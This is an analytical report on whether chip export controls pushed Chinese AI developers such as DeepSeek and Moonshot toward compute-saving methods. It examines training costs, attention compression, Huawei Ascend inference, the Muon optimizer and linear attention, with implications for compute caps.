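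Hardware still mattered more for speed than this kind of clever engineering. Zhao and colleagues calculate that chips joined by InfiniBand could theoretically produce at most 67 tokens per second for one user of V3, because every layer has to send tokens to experts on other chips. With Nvidia's later GB200 system, which connects 72 chips at 900 GB/s, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

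DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour, and assumed a rental price of $2 each:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

The main stage of training took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and turning it into an assistant that follows instructions took 5,000.

The reported number of GPU-hours is plausible. Zhao and colleagues measured a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day on the 2,048 chips. At that rate, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million GPU-hours, which closely matches the reported number. Both the speed and the reported hours come from DeepSeek, but they appear in separate documents, so there is little reason to suspect a much larger final run.

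The $5.6 million figure leaves out large costs. DeepSeek excluded earlier research and the experiments in which it compared designs, algorithms and data, and the figure also omits any runs that failed before the final one. The tests of 8-bit training give an idea of the scale. DeepSeek-V2 needs about 155 GFLOP per training token, so training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes around $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Training it twice, once in 8 bits and once in 16, would use about 8% as much compute as V3's main training run for a single experiment on one method.

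DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 also excludes the cost of developing the earlier models that V3 depended on. V3's design came largely from DeepSeek-V2. In the last stage of training, which cost only $10,000 by DeepSeek's count, V3 learned from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models.

The $2 rental price spreads the cost of the hardware over years of use, but somebody had to buy it first. Based on Zhao and colleagues' cost estimates for different networks, the network alone for a 2,048-chip cluster would cost about $9 million, more than the entire claimed cost of training. Fortune (2025) reported that High-Flyer began acquiring Nvidia-based computing systems in 2019 and owned more than 10,000 high-end chips, which proved critical once the US restricted sales. No public record establishes how many chips it had, and ChinaTalk gives a much higher figure, the analyst Dylan Patel's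 guess of more than 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

The $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of renting the chips and repeating the final run with every design decision already made. It is a poor measure of the cost of becoming able to make such a model, so comparing it with an American company's yearly spending on research and chips is meaningless. A cap on the operations in a single training run would apply to V3's $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP but would probably miss the earlier experiments, whereas a cap on the supply of chips would constrain both.

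### What Liang Wenfeng said about chips

Liang's best-known remark on the controls comes from the July 2024 interview, five months before V3. When Waves asked whether DeepSeek planned to raise money, he said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This shows that he felt the shortage, but not that the shortage made DeepSeek inventive, and he did not claim that it had.

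His other answers are mixed. Asked why DeepSeek had not copied Llama's design, as most Chinese companies did, he said the company wanted to build stronger models with limited resources, so it had to study new designs. That is close to what the theory of induced innovation predicts. But he also attributed China's weakness in innovation to a lack of confidence and of knowledge about how to organise talented people, not to a lack of capital.

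Liang said latent attention began when a young researcher reviewed how attention designs were evolving and thought of an alternative. A team then spent months making it work. He also said anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster without asking permission. A company that allows this has chips to spare for unproven ideas, at least some of the time, and latent attention, its best-known method, may owe as much to that freedom as to the shortage.

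Liang also estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones, with a factor of two coming from weaker model designs and training methods and another factor of two from using data less well. The US controls had been in force for 21 months by then, so either the shortage had not yet had much effect on efficiency across the Chinese industry, or the industry had started even further behind.

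Two years later he was more confident. In 2026 DeepSeek raised money from outside investors for the first time, and a purported transcript of his meeting with them began to circulate. In a translation published by The Low Down, a newsletter from the firm Momentum Works, he says that DeepSeek has a real cost advantage over American laboratories: "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability". This is the closest Liang has come to stating the theory himself. Momentum Works warns that he has not confirmed the recording, and he was trying to raise money from the people he was speaking to.

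The Chinese outlet Yicai reported on a transcript of the same meeting. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that the founder called computing power the biggest constraint and said the main gap with the United States was in resources, not know-how. Swissinfo's *Fundador de DeepSeek señala al acceso a computación como la mayor brecha* adds, from Yicai's account, that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, trailed the leading American companies by 12 to 18 months, and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their compute.

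Part of that twentyfold saving comes from DeepSeek training its model later. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, then matching a model from 12 to 18 months earlier takes about three to five times less compute than the original did. The remaining factor of four to seven would reflect DeepSeek's own skill, whatever it learned from other companies' work, and any overstatement of the saving.

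### How far the shortage explains V3's methods

The methods differ a great deal in how well they suit the H800 and in how much of them was new.

| Method | What it mainly saves | Does it suit the H800's slower link? | What it built on |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | Traffic inside a server | Yes, and DeepSeek gives this as the reason | Existing ways of dividing a model |
| DualPipe | Time that chips spend waiting | Yes | Published pipeline schedules, including ZeroBubble |
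| Limit of four servers per token | Traffic between servers | Partly, since NVLink takes over some of the work | A similar rule in DeepSeek-V2 |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic time, memory and some traffic | Partly | Published low-precision methods and Nvidia's own support |
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | No, it adds traffic | Google's earlier designs and DeepSeek-V2 |
| Latent attention | Memory while answering | No | DeepSeek-V2 |
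| Multi-token prediction | Training data, and users' waiting time | No | Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta |

Latent attention and DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts were in use before V3, so DeepSeek did not invent them to cope with this training run. But the shortage could already have shaped DeepSeek-V2, which appeared 19 months after the first controls. The general mixture-of-experts approach predates the controls. In 2021, researchers at Google, which had plenty of chips, published GShard, the design DeepSeek compares its own with. DeepSeek changed it by using more and smaller experts and by letting every token use a shared one.

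DualPipe and the decision against tensor parallelism both suit the H800's particular weakness, and DeepSeek's engineers attribute both to the hardware. DualPipe is the better evidence of induced invention, because avoiding tensor parallelism was a choice among known options. But DeepSeek reports that DualPipe also has advantages where communication isn't a heavy burden. In Hicks's terms, it may be an invention that would have been profitable even at the old prices, but that developers with H100s hadn't needed enough to look for.

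Latent attention is the technique whose link to the chip shortage is hardest to judge. It saves memory, which Nvidia did not cut on the H800, and Liang traced it to one person's curiosity. But a company with few chips has a strong reason to serve more users on each, however fast the links between them. Google, which had more chips, worked on the same problem and published a less thorough solution, grouped-query attention. Liang's account suggests that a richer laboratory could have had the idea, but it is much less certain that one would have spent months of a team's time on it.

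The shortage best explains DualPipe and the decision not to use tensor parallelism, which keep the chips busy but don't reduce the number of operations in a training run. They would have helped DeepSeek under a cap on chip output, but not under a training cap that counts operations. Most of V3's saving in operations per token came from mixture of experts, which Google had developed without such a shortage.

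## DeepSeek-V4 and serving models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3, in two sizes. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can work with a million tokens of text at once, enough for several long novels. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimates that V4-Pro's reasoning is about three to six months behind that of the best American models.

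With V3, DeepSeek's engineers had worked hardest on the H800's slow links between chips. By 2026, fast memory and the capacity to serve users had become scarcer. People were increasingly using models as agents, which carry out long tasks by calling tools such as web browsers and code editors. An agent's record of its task can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the model may have to read and store all of it to write a few lines. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a September successor to V4-Flash, lists the main obstacles to cheaper service as the computation needed to read prompts, the capacity of fast memory and disks, and the speed of moving data.

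DeepSeek also dropped V3's limit of four servers per token, because it found another way to divide the work among its chips.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's, and their strengths are almost the reverse of the H800's. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), by a Huawei laboratory director, compares the company's 384-chip CloudMatrix system with Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72. Per chip, Huawei's system had about 31% of the arithmetic speed and 41% of the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, but 1.6 times the bandwidth between chips. A developer moving from the H800 to Ascend would have less reason to reduce traffic between chips and more reason to save arithmetic and memory.

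### Sparse attention and two kinds of compression

With ordinary attention, processing the millionth token of a document takes a million comparisons in every layer. DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model with as many parameters as V3, avoids most of them with sparse attention. A small component called the indexer stores a short key for each earlier token and uses it to score that token's relevance to the new one. The model then runs full attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 0.2% of a million-token text. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes little computation.

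Sparse attention saves arithmetic but not memory, because any earlier token might be selected later. V3.2 therefore keeps V3's 576 numbers per token in each layer and adds 128 for the indexer. At two bytes per number, the KV cache for a million-token text (1,048,576 tokens, to be exact) takes up

$$(576 + 128) \times 2 \times 61 \times 1{,}048{,}576 \text{ bytes} \approx 83.9 \text{ GiB}$$

where a GiB is about 1.07 GB. This is the estimate of the team behind vLLM, an open-source program for running models. A single user with a text that long would fill most of the fast memory of a large chip.

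V4 shrinks the cache by merging neighbouring tokens into one entry of 512 numbers, using two methods that alternate from layer to layer.

- **Compressed sparse attention** stores one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted average of eight tokens, the four it stands for and the four before them, and the model learns the weights. The indexer then picks the most relevant entries.
- **Heavily compressed attention** stores one entry for every 128 tokens. So few entries remain that the model can attend to all of them without an indexer.

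In both kinds of layer, the model also sees the latest 128 tokens uncompressed.

| At 1,048,576 tokens | V3.2 layer | V4, compressed sparse | V4, heavily compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per stored entry | 1 | 4 | 128 |
| Stored entries | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 8,192 |
| Entries used for each new token | 2,048 | 1,024 (Pro) or 512 (Flash) | all 8,192 |
| Memory at two bytes per number | 1,408 MiB | 320 MiB | 8 MiB |

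A model with 30 compressed sparse layers and 31 heavily compressed ones needs $30 \times 320 + 31 \times 8 = 9{,}848$ MiB, or about 9.6 GiB. The 30 layers with milder compression take up nearly all of it.

Merging tokens loses detail, because the same 512 numbers have to describe four or 128 tokens instead of one. An entry that covers 128 tokens, about a paragraph, probably preserves the paragraph's subject better than a date or a name in it. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that when V4-Pro had to find the right one of eight similar items in a long text, its score stayed above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but was 0.59 at a million. Compression may not be the main cause of the drop, since other models also get worse with very long texts, and DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic long-text benchmarks. Measuring how much compression contributes would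 take a version of V4 trained without it.

### What DeepSeek reports at a million tokens

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP V3.2 uses to generate each token and 10% of its KV cache. V4-Flash needs 10% and 7%. These estimates compare whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of the new attention. V4-Flash, for example, needs less FLOP partly because it uses only about a third as many parameters per token as V3.2.

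The cache figure is easier to check. The vLLM calculation gives V4 about 11% of V3.2's cache when both use 16 bits per number, which is close to DeepSeek's figure of 10%. V4 also stores most of its cache at 8 bits per number and the indexer's part at 4, which roughly halves its size further.

The FLOP saving applies to the longest texts, where attention accounts for most of the arithmetic. On a short prompt, the experts do most of the computation, and V4-Pro uses a third more parameters per token than V3.2, so it may save little or nothing there. DeepSeek's production traffic on Ascend averaged about 98,000 input tokens in December 2026, about a tenth of the length used for the headline figures. Those figures therefore don't show that every chip could now serve almost four times as many users, and assuming so could overstate how much V4's attention would weaken a cap on chips.

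### 4-bit experts, overlapped communication and TileLang

Besides V4's attention mechanism, DeepSeek also changed how the model runs on a chip. Some of these changes make any chip more productive, while others mainly make it easier to use non-Nvidia chips.

Nearly all of V4-Pro's parameters are in its experts. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts with about 66 million parameters apiece, for a total of 1.55 trillion. In 8 bits they would fill 1.55 TB of memory, and DeepSeek halved this by releasing them in 4 bits. It included the rounding to 4 bits in the last stage of training so that the model would learn to tolerate it. On current chips, multiplying a 4-bit parameter by an 8-bit number takes as long as multiplying two 8-bit numbers, so the smaller parameters save memory and the time needed to read them, but not computing time. DeepSeek estimates that future chips could do the arithmetic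 a third more efficiently.

V4 extends an idea from V3's training to serving by overlapping communication with calculation. Its software divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip calculates for one wave, it receives the data for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested this on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and found it 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong version without the overlap, and up to 1.96 times as fast where a quick response mattered most. At V4's release, DeepSeek published only the Nvidia version of the code.

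DeepSeek also worked out how fast the links need to be. Sending a token with $h$ numbers to an expert and back takes $3h$ bytes, and the expert performs $6hd$ operations on it, where $d$ is the expert's internal width, 3,072 in V4-Pro. The links can keep up if a chip performs no more than

$$\frac{6hd}{3h} = 2d = 6{,}144$$

operations for each byte they carry. By this rule, a chip that performs 1,034 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the figure reported for Huawei's Ascend 950DT, needs links of about 170 GB/s. The 950DT's links carry up to 2,000 GB/s, counting both directions. Even a chip with much slower links could run V4-Pro without waiting for data, and DeepSeek advises chipmakers not to spend silicon on bandwidth beyond this point.

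TileLang is a programming language for kernels, the small programs that run on the chip itself. DeepSeek's engineers used it to fuse most of the hundreds of small operations in V4's design, each with its own overhead, into larger ones. TileLang also makes code easier to move between chips. According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, a chipmaker adapts TileLang to its hardware once, and programs written in it can then run there. A major reason developers stay on Nvidia chips is the years of software written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, so TileLang probably does the most of the three techniques to make Huawei's chips usable. It doesn't reduce the number of calculations a model needs.

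Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) write in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* that DeepSeek designed V4 partly for inference on Ascend. DeepSeek's account of its number formats supports this. DeepSeek chose a standard 4-bit format for the indexer so that as many kinds of chip as possible could run the model, although other formats were more accurate in its tests. A developer with all the Nvidia chips it wanted would have had less reason to accept the lower accuracy.

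### V4.1-Flash and cheaper prompts

DeepSeek went further with V4.1-Flash, which has 40 layers. The first 20 process the whole prompt, and the other 20 take their record of it from the output of the twentieth layer. Only the last part of the prompt, equal in length to the uncompressed window, has to go through all 40. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text, which nearly halves the computation needed to process the prompt.

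DeepSeek reduced the cache further by letting groups of layers share one copy and by storing each value in 4 bits. Excluding the fixed-size window of recent tokens, V4.1-Flash's cache takes up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's. V3 needed 70,272 bytes per token. V4.1-Flash does not use the heavily compressed attention that DeepSeek had introduced five months earlier.

Two of the changes move data from fast memory to cheaper storage. DeepSeek keeps the caches of earlier prompts on disk or in ordinary memory, so when an agent returns with the same record plus a few new lines, the model doesn't have to process the whole record again. V4.1-Flash needs about an eighth as much space for these caches as V4-Flash did. It also has 196 billion parameters in a lookup table called Engram, and the server can fetch the entries a token needs from ordinary memory. Disks and ordinary memory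 can partly substitute for AI chips when chips are scarce, and export controls on AI chips or a cap on chip output probably wouldn't cover them.

### The Ascend inference code of December 2026

DeepSeek serves its models with software called DeepInfer. It first released DeepInfer on 20 October 2026, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). On 1 December, DeepSeek added the code it uses in production on the Ascend 950DT.

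ITHome's *国产算力换挡提速* reports DeepSeek's announced figures for V4.1-Flash serving real users. With an average input of 98,000 tokens, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens per second. At off-peak prices, each chip earned 118 yuan (about $17.60) an hour. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) describes the data as a two-hour snapshot from that day, so they don't show how the service performs over weeks.

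DeepSeek also published figures for an unnamed competing chip. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据* (2026), the median wait on that chip was 205 milliseconds, and an Ascend earned about 37% as much per hour as that chip did. TecnoAndroid identifies the competitor as a Blackwell-class Nvidia chip, the generation after the H100. The other speeds below also come from TecnoAndroid, a secondary source, so they deserve more caution than the production data.

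| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Share of Nvidia Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 8-bit arithmetic | about 1,034 trillion operations per second | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 50% |
| Reading prompts | 26,030 tokens per second | 33% |
| Generating text, at equal speed per user | about 6,800 tokens per second | about 30% |
| Revenue per hour | 118 yuan | about 37% |

Before the latest work, one Ascend generated 2,469 tokens per second, so the gain is about 2.75-fold on the same chip. Part of the gain came from spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. When a chip generates text, it spends much of its time fetching experts' parameters from memory. If a layer has 256 experts, each chip holds eight of them when they are spread over 32 chips and four when they are spread over 64. Each fetch then serves twice as many users. More data has to cross between chips, but the Ascend has plenty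 of link capacity. The rest of the gain came from faster kernels and communication code and from a new version of Huawei's own software.

When writing text, the Ascend's share of Blackwell's output is well above its 17% share of the rated arithmetic, because writing depends more on memory bandwidth. But the Ascend has 50% of Blackwell's bandwidth and still writes less text per unit of bandwidth. Reading prompts depends mostly on arithmetic, yet the Ascend reads at 33% of Blackwell's rate, almost twice what its rating suggests. Either Blackwell's software leaves more of the chip's capacity unused than the Ascend's does, or the two ratings aren't strictly comparable.

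An Ascend reads prompts about a third as fast as a Blackwell, but DeepSeek measured a difference of only 72 milliseconds in waiting times, probably because of its stored caches. Users send an average of 98,000 tokens at a time, and TecnoAndroid reports that DeepSeek finds 97.2% of what it needs in the caches, which leaves about 2,700 new tokens to read. At the speeds in the table, reading them takes about 105 milliseconds on an Ascend and 35 on a Blackwell, a difference of 70 milliseconds. The close match with DeepSeek's measurement may be partly luck, since a chip's total speed isn't the speed that one request gets, but it suggests that storage can largely make up for slow arithmetic. The caches would help much less when a user pastes in a long new document.

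DeepSeek claimed that its software gives Ascend world-class latency and cost. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times repeated the claim and quoted an analyst who presented the release as proof that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's. The production data support only the weaker conclusion that Ascend can serve a strong model to many users at acceptable speed. They can't show that it does so cheaply, because DeepSeek did not disclose what the chips cost to buy, power and maintain, as Lianhe Zaobao points out. Even with 37% of a Blackwell's revenue, an Ascend is the better buy if the Blackwell costs DeepSeek more than 2.7 times as much to own and run.

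Other companies will not get the same results by downloading the code. UDN's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* notes that a full online service also needs a system for managing stored caches, separate groups of chips for reading and writing, and load balancing among them. DeepSeek kept its own cache manager private. Chip supply is also a limit, with industry estimates cited by TecnoAndroid putting 2026 production of the Ascend 950 series at a few hundred thousand because too much of the fast memory made in China fails in packaging.

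### Training on Huawei chips

DeepSeek disclosed which chips it trained V3 on, how many it used, and for how long. Its account of V4's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, gives the number of tokens, the batch sizes and the learning rates, but not the type of chip, the number of chips or the training time. The Ascend tests in the same report concern inference. TecnoAndroid reports that the company still trains on Nvidia chips and is moving inference to Chinese ones.

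Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, estimated at six operations per active parameter per token. That is three times the figure for V3 by the same rule. V4-Pro's true figure is higher because the rule ignores the arithmetic of attention. DeepSeek used whatever it had saved through better methods to train a much larger model rather than to use fewer chips.

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutes announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on Ascend chips. Post-training is the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Citing a Shenzhen government post, Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that the team used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips and updated all of the model's parameters. The post did not name DeepSeek among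 the institutions.

Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend chips shows that they can run the training calculation for a very large model, which is harder than running the finished model. But post-training is usually a much smaller job than pre-training, and for V3 it took about 0.2% of the GPU-hours. If the chips matched those in Tan's comparison and ran at 39% of their rated speed, as V3's H800s did, 1,000 of them would need about a year to pre-train V4-Pro. Ten thousand would need five weeks if they worked together as efficiently and failures did not keep interrupting the run, but a post-training run on 1,000 chips can't test either condition.

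On 3 November, STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says the report relied on unnamed industry sources. The report did not specify which Ascend chip, though the 950 series would be the obvious candidate. Even if the plan is real, DeepSeek could fall back on Nvidia chips for the hardest parts. Feng writes that Chinese chipmakers have struggled with training. Until a developer documents a frontier pre-training run on Huawei hardware, the case that Ascend can replace Nvidia's chips rests on inference.

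### Whether the shortage led to these methods

All of these methods came after the controls, so the chip shortage could have prompted them, but several of the ideas came from elsewhere. DeepSeek credits the split between reading and writing layers to a 2024 design called YOCO. Other researchers had already shared caches between layers and overlapped communication with calculation. DeepSeek's contribution was to combine the ideas in one large model and make them work at scale. That kind of research takes a lot of computing, which suggests that DeepSeek had enough chips for many experiments despite the shortage.

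Only some of the methods save the scarce resource. Those that shrink the cache do, because Chinese fast memory is in short supply and Ascend chips read theirs more slowly than Blackwell chips do. V4.1-Flash also halves the arithmetic needed to read input text, and arithmetic is the Ascend's greatest weakness. But long agent tasks strain the memory of every developer's chips, and DeepSeek gives those tasks, not export controls, as its reason for compressing the cache. So an American company with the same users would have wanted the same savings.

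The work on Ascend software is more clearly a response to the shortage. DeepSeek probably wouldn't have spent months on a second family of chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted. Similarly, machine makers in the 1860s made Indian cotton easier to spin without getting more yarn from American cotton. The chip shortage led engineers to improve a substitute by using its main advantage, its fast links.

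The 2.75-fold gain looks less remarkable beside the gains on chips that engineers could buy freely. Shan and colleagues tracked V4-Pro on several of these chips after its release. On Nvidia's B200, software alone raised output per megawatt about 1.7-fold in six weeks. On AMD's MI355X, it raised output more than 100-fold in 26 days, but the model had been so slow at first that it was barely usable. Large early gains are normal when nobody has yet written good code for running a new model on a chip. Export controls can explain why DeepSeek's engineers did this work for Huawei's chips, but most of the gain came from the chip's unused capacity.

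That unused capacity makes it harder to decide how a cap should count chips. If a treaty counted them by their rated arithmetic speed, an Ascend 950DT would count as 17% of a Blackwell but write text at about 30% of its speed. Developers would then have a reason to favour chips with modest arithmetic speed and fast memory, and could serve considerably more users without breaking the limit. A training cap that counts operations would not have this weakness, and most of what DeepSeek did for V4's users would not help it train a more capable model under such a cap.

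## Other Chinese developers: Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Tencent

DeepSeek's savings could come from one unusually good team. But if the shortage itself pushes developers to save compute, other Chinese companies under the same controls should be doing it too, and several are. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi chatbot, has reported large savings in both training and serving its models, and Alibaba and MiniMax have used some of the same ideas. However, most of those ideas came from outside China, and Moonshot still lacks the capacity to serve everyone who wants its models.

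### Mooncake and the reuse of stored prompts

A model answers a question in two stages, first reading the prompt and then writing the answer. When the same chips do both, one user's long prompt can delay other users' answers.

Mooncake, the system that serves Kimi, uses separate groups of chips to read prompts and write answers. Like DeepSeek's service, it also stores the KV caches of earlier prompts in ordinary memory and on disks, which would otherwise be partly idle. In an hour of real traffic published in *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024), two requests arrived three seconds apart and shared their first 6,144 tokens. The later one was 6,472 tokens long, so the chips had only 328 new tokens to read, about 5% of the prompt.

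Qin and colleagues compared Mooncake with vLLM, which ran both stages on the same chips. They ran the tests on servers with Nvidia's A800, an export version of the A100, using a stand-in model with the same design as Llama 2 70B.

| Test | Share of prompt text already stored | Extra requests that Mooncake handled within the time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | about 0% | 20% |
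| Questions about long documents | over 80% | 40% |
| Real Kimi traffic, replayed | about 50% | about 75% |
| Simulated prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens | 50% | 50% to 525% |

The 525% comes from a simulation in which long prompts disrupted vLLM so badly that it had to handle requests one at a time. The 75% is the better guide to real use, but part of that gain comes from separating the two stages, which Splitwise, a 2023 design by researchers mostly at Microsoft, had already done. Qin and colleagues write that Splitwise motivated them early in Mooncake's development. *To Keep or Not to Keep* (2026) describes Mooncake's own addition as the shared store of caches between the two groups of chips.

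The shortage affected what Moonshot worked on. Qin and colleagues complain that earlier research assumed enough chips for every request, whereas a company in their position could not just add servers when demand rose. They therefore wrote software that predicts how busy the chips that write replies will be. If a request could not finish in time, the software rejects it before any chip has read it. When they replayed 23,000 real requests at double speed, this cut rejections from 4,183 to 3,589. A company that could rent more chips would have had little reason to work on this. However, Qin and colleagues describe overload as a problem for many providers, not only Chinese ones.

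### Muon, which saves compute in training

Moonshot's largest published saving in training comes from its optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors on each batch of text into changes to its parameters. AdamW, the usual choice, sets the size of the change separately for each parameter. Muon works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any matrix of changes $M$ is the product of three simpler ones:

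$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the directions of change, and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of the change in each direction. Muon drops $\Sigma$ and uses $UV^{\top}$. Directions with strengths of 10 and 0.1 both end up with a strength of 1, so a few dominant directions no longer take up nearly all of the learning. Calculating the three matrices exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication.

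Keller Jordan and colleagues, working outside China, introduced Muon in 2024 and showed that it worked on small models. Moonshot's engineers found that its advantage faded as they trained larger models on more text, because some parameters kept growing. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) describe two fixes, shrinking all the parameters slightly at every step, as AdamW does, and rescaling each matrix's changes according to its shape.

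They then trained models of five sizes, from 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters, with each optimizer. They fitted a curve to each set of results, where $L$ is the loss and $C$ is the compute used for training:

$$L_{\text{Muon}} = 2.506\,C^{-0.052} \qquad L_{\text{AdamW}} = 2.608\,C^{-0.054}$$

From these curves they estimate that Muon needs about 52% of the FLOP that AdamW needs to reach the same loss.

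Muon's saving may be smaller for a large model, because AdamW's curve falls slightly faster as compute grows. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, with a version of Muon. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or about 8,500 times the compute of the largest model in the test. If the fitted curves held at that scale, Muon would need about three-quarters of AdamW's compute instead of half. Rounding in the published exponents could put that figure anywhere between about 60% and 90%, and curves fitted to small models may not hold for one this large.

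Liu and colleagues also trained the same 16-billion-parameter model with each optimizer on 1.2 trillion tokens. The Muon version scored higher on a coding test (37.2 against 29.3) and on competition mathematics (19.8 against 16.1), about the same on a test of general knowledge (60.4 against 60.2), and lower on a set of hard reasoning tasks (43.2 against 45.3).

Other researchers have since tested Muon with mixed results. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) trained models of Nvidia's Nemotron design with it, using up to about $5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, and found that it matched or beat AdamW throughout. *Dion* (2025) notes that Moonshot's software repeats some calculations on many chips, and estimates that the repetition would become a bottleneck in a run the size of Llama 3 405B's.

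Unlike DeepSeek's DualPipe, Muon reduces the number of operations in a training run, so it would help a developer under a training cap. If a run with Muon needs 52% to 75% of the compute it would otherwise need, the permitted compute would go 1.3 to 1.9 times as far. Developers can get that gain only once, and the shortage had little to do with it, since the idea came from abroad and a company with 100,000 chips would want it as much as one with 2,000.

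### Linear attention at Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax

With ordinary attention, the KV cache grows with every token. Linear attention replaces the cache with a table of fixed size, so a million-token text needs no more memory than a thousand-token one. It is hard to make the table keep the information that matters.

Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, corrects the table instead of only adding to it. Each token has a key, which says where to look, and a value, which says what to store. Leaving out the fading of old entries, the update is

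$$S_{\text{new}} = S + (v - Sk)\,k^{\top}$$

where $S$ is the table, $k$ is a key of length one and $v$ is the value. $Sk$ is what the table currently returns for that key, so the model writes only the difference between the old value and the new one. If a contract first gives a delivery date of 3 May and later changes it to 10 May, simple adding would leave a blend of the two dates. With the correction, the table returns the new date. The table still has limited room, and entries with similar keys interfere with each other as a text gets longer.

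Moonshot therefore uses ordinary attention in every fourth layer. Only those layers need a growing cache, which makes the total cache up to 75% smaller, according to *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports text generation up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. On every task tested, its 48-billion-parameter model did better than a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. The saving is much smaller on short prompts, because an ordinary cache is small to begin with.

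Linear attention has a long history outside China. *Transformers are RNNs* presented it in 2020. Kimi Delta Attention extends Gated DeltaNet, which *FlyWheel* (2026) credits to Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh. Kautz and Hatamizadeh work at Nvidia, and Yang also worked on Kimi Linear.

Alibaba used Gated DeltaNet in its Qwen3-Next model, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), another developer's report. That developer tried both Gated DeltaNet and Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, and found that Kimi Delta Attention scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics. This supports Moonshot's claim about quality, but it compares two kinds of linear attention and doesn't show how much either saves over ordinary attention. MiniMax built its MiniMax-01 model on its own kind, Lightning Attention, which *Exact Linear Attention*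 (2026) cites alongside Moonshot's.

The chip shortage may not be why three Chinese companies turned to linear attention. Nvidia, which has no trouble getting its own chips, made a similar choice in its Nemotron models, where many layers use Mamba, another design with a fixed-size memory. Long prompts take a lot of computation for every developer, and the Chinese companies may have been reading the same papers.

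### Kimi K3 and the ordinary pace of progress

Moonshot combined all of these methods in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that it announced in July 2026. Moonshot says K3 trails only the best American models. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use full attention, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), based on the published configuration. Mooncake serves the model, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from stored caches. In Mooncake's 2024 traffic, caches could have supplied at most 55% of the input, even with unlimited storage. Coding agents repeatedly send the same long record, which probably explains much of the difference.

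Moonshot claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the "overall scaling efficiency" of K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of training compute. Moonshot does not say in its launch post how it measured the figure, which combines the effects of the new attention mechanism, a sparser mixture of experts, and better data and training recipes.

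Even at face value, a 2.5-fold gain is not fast. K2 and K3 came out a year apart, and the eight-month halving time from *Algorithmic progress in language models* implies a gain of about 2.8-fold in a year. The two measures may not match exactly, but Moonshot, which has been under export controls for its whole existence, seems to have improved at about the pace the field was keeping before the shortage.

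Moonshot used the gain to build a larger model, as DeepSeek did with V4. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, up from 32 billion in K2, so generating a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic.

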